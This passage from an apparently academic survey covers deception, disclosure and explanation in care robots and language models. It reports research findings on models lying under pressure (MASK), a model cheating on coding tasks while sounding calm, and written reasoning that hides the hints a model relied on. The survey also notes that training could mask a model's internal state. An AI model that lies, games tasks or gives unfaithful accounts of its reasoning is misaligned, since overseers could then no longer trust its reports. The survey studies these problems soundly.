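The lie to Maria meets these conditions less well than the approval ratings suggest. It serves her interests by sparing her the shock of learning again that her husband is dead. But it hardly increases her autonomy, because she may now refuse dinner or sit by the door to wait for him. It may also fail to prevent harm if she grows anxious when he doesn't come. The robot could instead ask her to tell it about her husband, an option Rosero and colleagues did not offer. This would avoid the subject of his death without adding a false belief.

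IEEE's guidance on systems that recognise or display emotions also accepts that deception might be necessary in the care of children or older people (under the heading *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?*). It requires the designer to justify the deception and an outside authority, such as a licensing body, to certify the justification. This is a good safeguard against manufacturers who confuse a resident's interests with their own. An authority could approve a general policy for answering questions about dead relatives, but it could hardly approve each answer.

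Consent is a simpler justification where people can give it. A person who plays poker with a robot expects it to bluff, so a large bet on a weak hand violates no expectation and is not even deception under Danaher's definition. Consent covers only the false signals that belong to the game, and only for people who know they are playing. The player still has grounds to complain if the robot reads the cards reflected in the player's glasses, or says that the game is for play money when it isn't.

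Maria can't give this kind of consent any more. She might have given it earlier by telling her family after the diagnosis that she would rather hear a kind lie than relive a death. Such an instruction would be better evidence of her wishes than the robot designer's guess, although she may have changed in ways she did not foresee.

### What disclosure costs

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measures how much cooperation a bot loses when people are told it is a bot. It also points out that a machine passing as human can't ask people for consent first, because asking would reveal that it is a machine.

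The researchers recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players cooperate or defect. A player always does better by defecting, but two players who cooperate do better than two who defect. The researchers paired 350 people with another person and 348 with a bot that rewarded cooperation and punished long spells of defection but not occasional lapses. They gave about half of each group false information about whether their partner was human.

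People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they had been told about their partner. Cooperation between humans declined over time, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But labelling any partner as a bot lowered cooperation throughout the game by about ten percentage points, or five rounds in a game of fifty, which cancelled the bots' advantage. The researchers also told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made practically no difference.

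The players lost out as well as the bots, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. Something similar could happen in a nursing home if residents ignored a robot's sensible advice because it came from a machine. But the experiment measured cooperation in one game, with a partner that communicated only through its moves. In other situations, disclosure may help. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to criticise a product or a performance when talking to a bot, because they don't have to worry about its feelings. A resident might likewise find it easier to undress in front of something they know is a machine.

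The paper raises the possibility that society could agree in advance to let machines pass as human in some settings, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weak, as the paper partly concedes. The jury knows about the screen and agreed to it, whereas someone who takes a bot for a person doesn't know that anything is hidden. Five lost rounds in fifty matter, but that seems a modest loss to accept so that people know whom they are dealing with.

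### Whether language models say what they believe

If a language model tells a resident that the robot has no camera when it does, the model may be lying or mistaken. A test that only checks whether answers are true can't distinguish lying from error. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests of honesty for measuring accuracy instead.

MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. It then asks again in a situation that puts the model under pressure to lie, for example because its instructions give it a role in which the truth is unwelcome. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model has lied. Comparing the first answer with the facts measures accuracy separately. For a robot that does have a camera, there are four possible results:

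| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has a camera | It has a camera | Accurate and honest |
| It has a camera | It has no camera | Accurate belief, but a lie |
| It has no camera | It has no camera | Mistaken but honest |
| It has no camera | It has a camera | A lie that happens to be true |

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories, which together contain more than 1,500 examples. Some test whether a model will deny well-known facts, repeat a falsehood it has already told, or invent statistics. In another, the model's private instructions state a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. This category needs no neutral question, because the instructions already give the model the fact. It is also the closest to the case of a care robot whose manufacturer would prefer residents not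 to know about the camera.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness but still lied frequently under pressure. The researchers could make models more honest by directly adjusting their internal activity, which suggests that the models were able to give the honest answer. Progress since that study has been uneven. In November 2025, xAI reported that its model Grok 4.1 was dishonest in nearly half of MASK's cases, slightly more often than its predecessor.

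MASK has its own difficulties. It treats the neutral answer as the model's belief, so a model that tells the same lie in both situations would count as honest. Some of the categories also test something other than lying to a user. A model that continues a draft containing falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request, deceives the eventual readers, while the person who asked for the text knows what it is. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model gives way to pressure, but a high score can't rule out a consistent lie. Nor does MASK test honest design, because it compares statements with beliefs and ignores tone of voice. (Whether a simplified explanation can itself be a lie, as Charisi and colleagues suggest, depends on what the explanation is for.)

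### Testing for emotions inside the machine

The rule that a robot should display an emotion only when it has a corresponding internal state was hard to apply in 2019, because nobody could say what to look for in a trained system. Researchers now have some candidates for what to look for. In a 2026 study of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had the model write stories about characters with particular emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Each pattern also appeared in other situations where a person might feel that emotion.

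The researchers also artificially strengthened some of the patterns. With more "desperation", the model was more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Sometimes it cheated while its writing remained calm. The patterns therefore influence what the model does and are not just a by-product of emotional language.

Whether this satisfies IEEE's condition depends on how strictly one reads it. IEEE objects to a display of emotion when the system's internal state "does not represent that human emotion". Read literally, the condition is very easy to satisfy. A programmer could add a variable called "sad" to the curtain robot and have it play a sad voice whenever the variable is set to "yes". A more useful test would be whether the state affects the system's other behaviour in roughly the way the emotion affects people. The variable would fail this test, while the desperation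 pattern passes at least part of it.

Even so, an active pattern need not be the model's own emotion. A model has to represent a resident's sadness to answer her kindly, just as a novelist has to represent a character's. The Anthropic researchers found that the patterns mostly followed the emotion relevant to the text at that moment, not a lasting mood, and they did not claim that the model feels anything. Danaher might be more willing to attribute emotion to the model. Musiał notes that Danaher has counted observable brain activity as a kind of behaviour, and patterns inside a model could qualify on the same grounds. But the patterns come from training on human writing, so Musiał's question about the best explanation applies to them too.

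In a care robot, a language model often chooses the words and a separate speech program turns them into sound. If the manufacturer has set the speech program to "warm", the robot will sound tender whatever is happening inside the language model. An investigator checking whether the tenderness is honest would have to test whether the model's internal state causes the tone, and with a fixed voice setting it does not.

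The finding about calm cheating also suggests that training could hide a model's internal state. For example, a company might train a model to stop sounding desperate because customers find it unpleasant. If the training removed the desperate language but not the underlying internal pattern, the model would look more composed than it is, and the company would have created something close to hidden state deception. For a system that acts on its own, this is arguably worse than displaying an emotion with no corresponding internal state, because people would lose a warning sign.

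### What the law requires

Disclosure laws deal mainly with whether people know they are talking to a machine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that they learn it is an AI no later than their first interaction. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

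The exception may not cover the curtain robot, because a resident with dementia who hears its voice in the dark might mistake it for a nurse, though a visitor hardly would. Under the Act's introductory text, companies should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A nursing home robot should therefore probably introduce itself, more than once. Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. If the robot listens for distress in residents' voices, the home has to inform them. Townsend and colleagues anticipated this duty with an extra rule.

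In the United States, the rules vary by state. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California's, in force since January 2026, requires this notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the company knows the user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

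These notices address false beliefs about what the machine is. They do much less about partial deception, since a person can read that a chatbot is artificial and still feel that it needs them. A care robot could announce every morning that it is an AI, then tell a resident that it missed her during the night, and still comply with the disclosure rules. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban might well cover a company that used the robot's displays of affection to empty a resident's savings account, but it probably would not cover one that merely let her believe the robot had missed her.

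## Explaining moral decisions to people

A resident may know that she is dealing with a robot and still want to know why it won't open the curtains. The robot could give her an explanation, by stating what caused its choice, or a justification, by stating the norm that made the choice right.

| Kind of answer | What the robot might say |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "My camera showed that you were undressed, and you did not sound highly distressed." |
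| Justification | "People passing the window should not see you undressed, and that matters more than following your request." |
| Contrastive answer | "I could have opened them, but people outside would have seen you. Keeping them shut only meant not doing as you asked." |

The contrastive answer suits the question "Why did you not just open them?", which compares what the robot did with an alternative action, which philosophers call the foil. The answer can leave out whatever would be the same in both cases, such as the fact that the robot heard the request.

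Explaining a decision can be different from justifying it. If the curtain motor has jammed, the jam explains why the curtains are shut but doesn't justify refusing to open them. If the camera has failed and the robot tells a fully dressed resident that she is undressed, it appeals to a good norm but has the facts wrong. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision, and a robot can offer an admirable justification without naming them.

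### The why-button

In 2016, the IEEE suggested a "why-did-you-do-that button". *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype for programs written in Gwendolen, a language in which a program has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger and a condition. The prototype stores a trace of important events as the program runs, such as a new belief, an action or the choice of a plan. It answers a question by working backwards through the trace.

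For the curtain refusal, the chain might look like this:

1. The robot refused because it had selected a plan that contained the refusal.
2. It selected that plan because the resident asked for open curtains and the robot believed she was undressed.
3. It believed she was undressed because of something it perceived.

By default, the prototype stops explaining once it has given the reason for choosing the plan, but the user can click on a belief to ask where it came from. For each application, developers write a small dictionary that translates the program's terms into English.

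The chain ends at perception, so the resident can learn that the robot relied on its camera but not whether the camera was right. The curtain program defaults to "undressed", so the useful question after a camera failure would be "Why did you not believe I was dressed?" The prototype cannot answer that question, or "Why did you not just open them?", because it handles only questions about actions the robot performed and beliefs and goals it had. Koeman and colleagues left why-not questions to later work.

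The researchers had not formally evaluated the prototype, but they showed sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs and wind farms. The developers thought the explanations would be useful to their users. Those users are experts in aircraft and inspection, so what they understand is a poor guide to what a nursing home resident would understand.

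The button also gives the resident little justification. She would learn that being undressed made the difference, but not why the designers wanted it to. To explain that, the robot needs access to the norm behind the plan.

### Justifications from written norms

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, start from norms written in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has enough money for only one of them. It has two rules:

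- ⟨*o*⟩ **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*)): never leave the shop holding an object that you have not bought.
- ⟨*o*⟩ **F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*)): eventually leave the shop holding as many objects as possible.

**G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually". The ⟨*o*⟩ tells the program to count violations object by object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. The rule against stealing has a higher priority, and no number of extra purchases can outweigh a theft. (The ranked ethical policy for unmanned aircraft has a similar ordering.)

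The robot buys the glasses and leaves. If the user asks why it didn't bring everything, the program constructs an alternative in which it did, and compares the violations:

| Course of action | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses without paying | 1 | 0 |

The robot answers that it could have left with everything but would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. If the curtain rule were written in the same form, the robot could justify its refusal in the same way.

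The program also handles awkward questions. If the user asks why it bought nothing, it corrects the user and says that it bought the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, it says that this was impossible. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule. This last answer is good because it doesn't invent a preference, as a person in the same position might have.

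The translation into English is slightly less accurate than the comparison. The robot says its second rule obliges it to leave "while holding everything", but the formal rule only requires it to bring as much as it can. Kasenberg and colleagues chose this wording to avoid complicated sentences. This wording does little harm in a shop, but a resident who mistakes a flexible rule for an absolute one may give up on a request that the robot could partly grant.

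In a test of the explanations, 89 people read transcripts of conversations with the robot. Some read the full system's answers, some read vague answers that only mentioned more important rules without naming them, and some read literal answers that put the logic into English almost word for word. The full system's answers scored better on whether people understood what the robot was trying to say and felt that they understood how it made decisions. People also trusted the robot more with the full system's answers than with the literal ones. The advantage in trust over the vague answers fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060), although the paper's conclusion treats this hypothesis as confirmed.

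Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend logic for ethical machines partly because people can easily understand its rules. The literal version's poor scores are a reason not to assume that this holds for everyone. It contained phrases such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing", which a logician can work out but most residents would not try to.

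### Asking what a robot would do

People also want to know in advance what a robot will do. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) classifies users' questions to household robots. These include hypothetical questions, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", and questions about how a robot sets its priorities and who may give it orders.

A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque et al., 2019), describes how users can ask the shopping robot what it would have done without one of its norms. The robot answers that if it did not have to bring everything, it would simply have left the shop. If the user then says "make it so", the robot adopts the rule change. A resident could use such a system to find out whether the robot would open the curtains if it gave privacy less weight.

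Users can also add rules. In one example, the user forbids the robot to leave the shop after it has already left, and the robot then lists that rule among those it broke, although it did not have the rule when it left. An explanation of a past decision should therefore use the rules the robot had when it made the decision. New rules also take priority over old ones in this system, so Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that only trusted users should be able to remove rules, and that some moral rules might be permanent.

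Other hypothetical questions are about physical consequences. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it used to predict the outcome of each possible action. Their example is a person walking towards a hole. The simulation rates the danger to the robot and the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Outcome |
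|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

The robot picks the action that is least dangerous for the person, so here it goes right and bumps into them. If all actions are equally safe for the person, it picks one that is safe for itself. A robot with such a table could answer "What would you do?" by running the simulation without moving, and could add what would happen if it stood still. The experiment did not include such a conversation with a user.

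The researchers tested the method with small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena containing a virtual hole. A tracking system supplied the main robot with the position of everything in the arena. Twice a second, a laptop simulated about thirty possible moves for the robot, looking ten seconds ahead, and compared them. When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When a second robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, the main robot blocked its path and saved it in every run.

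Then the researchers added another "human", so that two robots headed for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The main robot had time to save at least one, but it sometimes started towards one, noticed the other and changed direction until it was too late for both. The researchers had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

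The failures show a limit of explaining decisions one at a time. Each time the robot turned, it could have given the good reason that someone was in danger. None of these reasons explains why it saved nobody. It failed because it reconsidered every half second and had nothing to make it stick to a choice. A truthful answer to "What would you do if two people were in danger?" would also have been uncomfortable, since small differences in timing decided whom it saved, if anyone.

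The working robot's reasoning was also more complicated than the table. It scored each move by adding a pull towards its own destination to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger. An explanation based on the simple rule would be roughly accurate, but someone investigating an unexpected move would need the actual scores.

### Reasons as part of the decision

The systems so far make a decision first and then generate an explanation of it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposes that a robot should decide by weighing arguments and base its explanation on those arguments.

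Their example is a hospital robot with a limited battery. Patients can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, but it learns only that they have called. If patients could state how urgent the task was, they would be tempted to exaggerate. The robot must therefore decide under uncertainty whether to answer a call or recharge.

The robot first lists the possible cases and the moral principles that apply in each. The strength of a reason is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for each action, adds the action's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary goals, and chooses the action with the highest total.

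Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance the patient needs resuscitation and a 95% chance they want water. The robot could fetch the water, but would then be stranded with an empty battery. If saving a life has an importance of 10 and avoiding a pointless breakdown has an importance of 1, the reason to answer has a strength of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the reason to recharge has a strength of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Leaving ordinary usefulness aside, the robot recharges. If saving a life instead has an importance of 100, the reason to answer has a strength of 5, and the robot goes to the patient.

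The stored arguments would make it possible to explain faithfully that the robot recharged because the patient probably only wanted water. This would be a terrible justification to the family of a patient who died, but it would at least let them see that the number 10 is what to object to.

Baum and colleagues concede that engineers could not verify that such a robot will always attempt a rescue, but they overstate their case in maintaining that its behaviour is always justifiable. Their method guarantees only that at least one relevant principle permits the action in at least one case the robot considers possible, and that the action has the highest total. If the weights are bad, the robot can give all its reasons and still be wrong. The paper also proposes the method without implementing it, and does not settle how to turn a large network of arguments into an answer that a patient can follow.

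### How explanations affect people

In 2017, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested whether people understand a robot better if they can see how it selects its actions. The robot moved around looking for people. Some observers saw only the robot, while others also saw a live diagram of its plan, with the active parts highlighted. The diagram substantially improved people's understanding of what the robot was doing, both in an online experiment with a video and in another with the robot in the room. In one condition, better understanding went along with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", so a display that makes a machine easier to understand may also encourage people to see a mind in it.

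The robot in these experiments made no moral decisions, and a diagram is not much use to a resident in bed. Spoken explanations are more practical, but they can be too long. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens them by using the foil as a filter. (BDI agents are programs that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions, like those behind the why-button.) In one example, a robot fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, one of which is that a colleague with a better coffee machine is out. If someone asks why the robot didn't borrow another person's card, two parts remain: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

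Winikoff then compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. The analysis covered 104 people, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. For both systems, median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

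People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suspects that readers had not expected it to toss the pancake. A curtain robot could make the same mistake by explaining why it didn't open the curtains fully when the resident wanted to know why it didn't open them a crack. It would do better to let her name the alternative.

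The results for trust need some caution. Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of questions about trust were inconsistent. This is a reasonable check, but it selects people by what the study measures. Winikoff also regards the systems in the scenarios as trustworthy, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision. Winikoff summarises a driving study by Omeiza and others that comes closer to testing this. In that study, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding, but they helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss.

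Justifications matter more when a robot has violated a norm. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people in total, on robots that had to violate one norm to follow another. Justifications reduced people's disapproval and restored their trust more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with the robot's decision. The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still think it generally makes trustworthy decisions.

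This is encouraging for the use of care robots, because a care robot will disappoint someone whichever norm it follows. But if a good justification restores trust, manufacturers have a strong incentive to provide one even if that justification played no part in the robot's decision.

### Fluent reasons from language models

A language model can easily produce a good justification because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people justify themselves. If someone asks it to explain an earlier answer, it generates a plausible reply. It does not look up a trace of the computation that produced the answer, as the why-button does.

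Researchers at Anthropic found a simple example in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is correct but is not the method it had used.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more promising because the answer can depend on what they have written. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning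 mentioned the hint.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude acknowledged using it 41% of the time and DeepSeek R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned one, so a detailed account can still be incomplete.

These rates apply to two models that are now old, and to hints simple enough to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR gave models more complicated hints that they had to work through in writing, and the models almost always revealed in their reasoning that they were using the hints. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when a task is hard enough to require it. The decision about the curtains is easy, though, and a model could make it without writing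 down any of the factors that mattered.

Explanations of moral decisions can also hide embarrassing influences. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models ambiguous stories about two people and asked, for example, which of them was likely to have committed a crime. The models sometimes followed a racial stereotype and then justified the answer with another detail of the story. When the researchers moved that detail to the other person, a model could still pick the same person and give a new justification. Katie Matton and colleagues extended this approach in 2025. They changed one concept in a question at a time, measured how much each change affected the answer, and compared these effects with the concepts that the model's explanation named as important. They too found explanations that concealed the influence of social bias.

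Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues reported a more hopeful result, also in 2025. They trained OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats, using randomly chosen weights for features like size and noise. The weights were not stated in the training data, but the models could report them with moderate accuracy when asked. Further training in reporting the weights made the reports more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered. Choosing a flat is much simpler than weighing privacy against distress, but the result suggests that training can make a model's account of itself more faithful as well as more persuasive.

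Engineers could similarly test a language model in the curtain robot by adding a line to its instructions saying that the curtain motor is expensive to repair, and changing nothing else. If the robot then refuses more often but still gives only privacy as its reason, its explanation is unfaithful. The resident might find that reason convincing, get dressed and ask again, and then be surprised when the robot gives another reason for refusing.

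### The right to an explanation in EU law

Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which IEEE quotes, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but Article 22, the binding article on automated decisions, does not. Article 22 applies to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For such decisions, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

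For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

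The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. The company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

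This is close to a contrastive explanation of the form "If you had been dressed, I would have opened the curtains." The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a fluent reason that a language model invents afterwards. But the Court requires an explanation, not a justification, so a company can comply by describing a policy that the customer considers unfair.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company which makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not settle the matter in advance by generally denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. (What an explanation might reveal to an attacker is a separate concern.)

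Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. Like the logging duty in Article 12, it will probably have no practical effect for these systems before December 2027.

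Neither law is likely to help the resident with her curtains, since a refusal that lasts until she gets dressed is much less serious than losing a contract. The position could change if the home used the robot's readings for a bigger decision, such as moving her to a closed ward because the robot detected severe distress in her voice on several mornings. She could then probably demand an explanation under Article 86, since Annex III covers emotion recognition. The nursing home would have to provide it, so before buying the robot, it should make sure the manufacturer can explain what the robot counts as severe distress.

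## How the four senses relate and who needs which

A manufacturer that explains its robot's decisions well may still fail to meet the other demands for transparency. Four variations on the care robot show how a system can be transparent in one sense but not another.

Suppose the robot has four thousand rules, and its developers have linked each one to a regulation, a piece of code and a test, so an inspector can trace any of them. If forty rules with nested exceptions bear on a single request, hardly anyone could understand why the robot kept the curtains shut. The gap between tracing a system's parts and understanding its behavior can be wider in trained systems. Fleisher (2022) points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that the developers of a neural network know how each unit works, how the units connect and which algorithm trained them, but not why the network does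 what it does.

Next, suppose engineers have proved that the curtain program follows its rule, and the maker then gives the robot a face that blushes. The proof still holds, but the face misleads people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a similar case, a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED. It has a safety certificate and announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, but a child may still come to believe that it cares.

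A third robot is a plain grey box with a label on its camera. It learned from recordings of carers, and nobody has checked which norms it picked up. Its appearance doesn't mislead people, but on its first morning it may open the curtains while a resident is undressed.

Finally, an explanation can be clear but false, as when the robot cites privacy although its motor has jammed. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites a similar case in software, an experiment in which researchers manipulated two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to hide the factor that mattered most to a decision.

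Strictly speaking, the robot with the jammed motor isn't intelligible either, because the resident has the wrong reason for its decision, even though she feels she understands it. Intelligibility therefore requires honesty about the reason. It doesn't require honesty about everything else, since a robot could explain its refusal truthfully while secretly filming her. Verification also depends partly on traceability, because engineers can't prove that a program follows a norm until someone has written the norm down.

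### When a simplification deceives

Intelligibility and non-deception can also conflict. Charisi and colleagues describe a system that extracts a million features from its input and weights each one separately. People can take in only a few of these, so an explanation has to name the most important ones and ignore the rest. Charisi and colleagues conclude that any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system is "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", and compare it to telling a child that babies come from the store.

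This conclusion is too hasty, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "You were undressed" mentions none of the million features, but it can still be true. It deceives the resident only if it gives her a false belief about something that matters to her, such as what would get the curtains opened.

Some philosophers also defend explanations that contain outright falsehoods. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls a falsehood "felicitous" if its inaccuracy does not stop it from contributing to our understanding. Her example is the ideal gas. The law *PV* = *nRT* relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. Real molecules do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference. The false assumption makes the law simpler and shows physicists what they can ignore.

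Fleisher applies this idea to explanations of AI. LIME approximates a neural network's behaviour around one decision with a simple weighted sum. The network doesn't compute such a sum, but the approximation can still show, for example, that an applicant's debts led the bank to refuse a loan. Fleisher is stricter about justifications. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of low income, the low income must have driven the decision.

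Not every convenient falsehood is felicitous. Sullivan's example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution which, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. People wanted the model to settle how to divide the blame between motorways and farms, and the assumption shifted blame towards farms. The modellers later removed it.

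Sullivan suggests several tests for telling the two apart. One of them checks whether the factors that an explanation leaves out really are irrelevant:

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every *Y* in *I*.

Here *X* is everything the system took into account, *b* is its decision, and *Y* is any selection from *I*, the factors the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing those factors must not change the decision. The explanation fails if the robot names only privacy but the cost of repairing the motor changed the decision.

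The test doesn't catch every misleading explanation. If privacy and the cost of repairs are each enough to make the robot refuse, removing the cost changes nothing and the explanation passes, even though the robot would also refuse if the resident were dressed. Engineers should therefore also change the factor named in the explanation and check that the decision changes.

It also matters whether listeners know they are hearing a simplification. Physicists know where the ideal gas law departs from the truth, as Sullivan notes, but most people don't know where an AI system's explanation does. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, argues that even an undisclosed falsehood can teach people something. The ozone "hole" was really an area where the layer had thinned, but people who took the word literally still learned that the shield had a dangerous weak spot. Lepoutre defends such falsehoods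 only where the benefits to understanding outweigh the costs, and mainly for complex and urgent matters that the public knows little about and that others actively misrepresent. A refusal to open curtains is not such a matter, and the robot can easily add "that's the short answer" and let the resident ask for more.

A good simplification should also survive further questions. The Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Lies-To-Children* describes false statements that prepare a child for more accurate ones. The story about the store doesn't do this, because the child will have to unlearn all of it.

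Charisi and colleagues are right that no short explanation of a complex system can be complete, but many short explanations can be true. Their argument is strongest when a decision results from thousands of small influences, none of which mattered much by itself. Naming the top three would then mislead the listener about what she asked, so the system should report that it has no short reason to give. For the curtain robot, such a report would reveal a fault, because under the norm a single fact, whether the resident is dressed, should nearly always determine the decision.

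### Dividing transparency by audience

What counts as a harmless omission depends on the listener. The resident doesn't care which version of the software is running, but an accident investigator does. Charisi and colleagues therefore divide transparency by who needs it. They distinguish four groups:

- Users need to know how the machine will behave without a laborious course of study. A care robot might let them choose between a few preset "ethics" options, though many people would probably keep the default.
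- Regulators, including accident investigators, need norms they can read and data about what happened.
- Lawyers and ethicists need to understand the norms, the method of reasoning and the recorded data. Manufacturers may regard the method as their own property.
- Society needs to know enough to decide which machines it wants at all. If it accepts them, Charisi and colleagues think it should share responsibility for their ethics.

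The standard IEEE 7001 turns this approach into grades. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the draft, list five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The draft's requirements for robots, in abbreviated form, include these two scales:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
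|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Device that records the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | Interactive manual or simulation | Time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | "Why did you just do that?" function | Log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | "What would you do if …?" function | Log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
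| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For users, the levels are separate options, and a robot can offer level 3 without level 1. For investigators, each level includes the ones below it.

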